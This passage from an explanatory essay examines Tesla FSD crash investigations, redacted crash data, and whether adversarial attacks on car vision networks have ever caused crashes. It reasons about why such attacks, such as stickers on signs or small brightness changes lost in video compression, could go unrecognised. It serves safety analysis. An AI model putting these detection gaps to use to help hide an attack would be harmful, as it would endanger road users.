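Sometimes the public learns only that the driver-assistance system was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of the data is redacted. The cause could be a misread lane line, the driver's steering, or something else.

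Jury verdicts also don't establish whether the network failed, because juries decide liability, and a manufacturer can be liable for misleading a driver even if the network's estimates were correct. In the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot, a California jury found the technology not responsible, according to Fortune (2023). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame for a different fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

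### What nine crashes can and cannot measure

Even if every such crash was reported, nine is too few to estimate their rate precisely. If the crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 per period of the same length.

To turn the count into a risk, an investigator would also need to know how far the cars drove in those conditions:

crash rate in fog = crashes in fog with FSD engaged / miles driven in fog with FSD engaged.

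Tesla has not published how many miles FSD drives in each kind of weather. The 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may seldom use it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather. Without that breakdown, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether FSD crashes more often in fog than in clear air, or more often than human drivers do in the same fog.

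The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency received the report of the fatal Arizona crash seven months after it happened.

The counts also depend on how incidents are discovered. By February 2026, the traffic-law investigation had grown to 80 incidents, 62 of them from driver complaints, according to Electrek. A driver will almost certainly notice the car running a red light, but if the car fails to detect a vehicle in the glare, the driver may brake in time and never learn that the cameras missed it. The visibility investigation counts only crashes, so it leaves out these near misses.

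Most of the evidence that could resolve disputed causes stays with the manufacturer. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its first response "in perpetuity". It said these included its assessment of a field incident and its analysis of FSD's effectiveness. Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors and give hostile people material to smear its brand. Those commercial concerns may be legitimate, but keeping the evidence confidential prevents outside researchers from rerunning the network on the images that preceded a crash.

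### Has anyone attacked a car this way?

No investigator appears to have publicly attributed a road crash to an adversarial perturbation. Researchers staged the known successful attacks on production cars, such as the one that made one car's stop-sign display fail in the tests described earlier.

In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They deliberately attacked the cars' perception without using gradients, a printer or any knowledge of the network. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues observed, that real attackers prefer simple tactics. The stopped cars were a nuisance, but stopping is usually safer than driving on.

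Incident databases are a weak check on whether subtler attacks have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor whose entry on the Tesla investigation, *US Regulators Probe Tesla FSD After Collisions Linked to AI System Failures* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. An attack can enter such a database only after someone has recognised it and a journalist has written about it.

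Companies may not be equipped to recognise an attack. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their own systems. The survey covered many industries and is now old, so it's only a rough guide to what a carmaker could detect today.

Investigators could also miss the physical evidence, since a sticker may look like graffiti and the attacker can remove it before they arrive. If someone had altered the camera's data inside the car by only a few brightness steps, compressing the stored video could erase the change. To confirm a suspicion, an engineer would have to run the same version of the network on the original images, with and without the suspected pattern. If Tesla has trouble identifying its own crashes in sunlight, it would probably have more trouble identifying one caused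 by a sticker.

A pattern left on a real sign would be harder to hide because it would affect many cars of the same model at the same place, and a cluster of crashes at one junction would attract attention. A long campaign against road signs therefore seems unlikely to go unnoticed, though a single attack on one car could.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

The number of attacks in the record depends on three things:

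expected recorded attacks = attempts × chance that an attempt causes a crash × chance that someone recognises the cause.

If nobody has tried an attack, the record will be empty however dangerous the attacks are. If ten attackers had each caused a crash, and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising each attack, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With a hundred such crashes, it would be about 0.003%. The empty record is therefore decent evidence against a large wave of successful attacks, but almost no evidence of how much damage one attack could do. Staged tests and simulations, such as those with the redesigned stop-sign patterns, are much better evidence of that.

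The crash record still gives manufacturers reason to fix failures in glare, fog and dust first. NHTSA calls these conditions relatively common, and on a clear evening every car heading west may face a low sun. An attacker has to choose a place, prepare a pattern and have a reason to attack. But the frequency of attacks, unlike that of fog, might depend on a network's weaknesses. If someone published a pattern that reliably stopped a popular model of driverless lorry, thieves would have a reason to print it, and past crash records would be a poor guide to how often they did.
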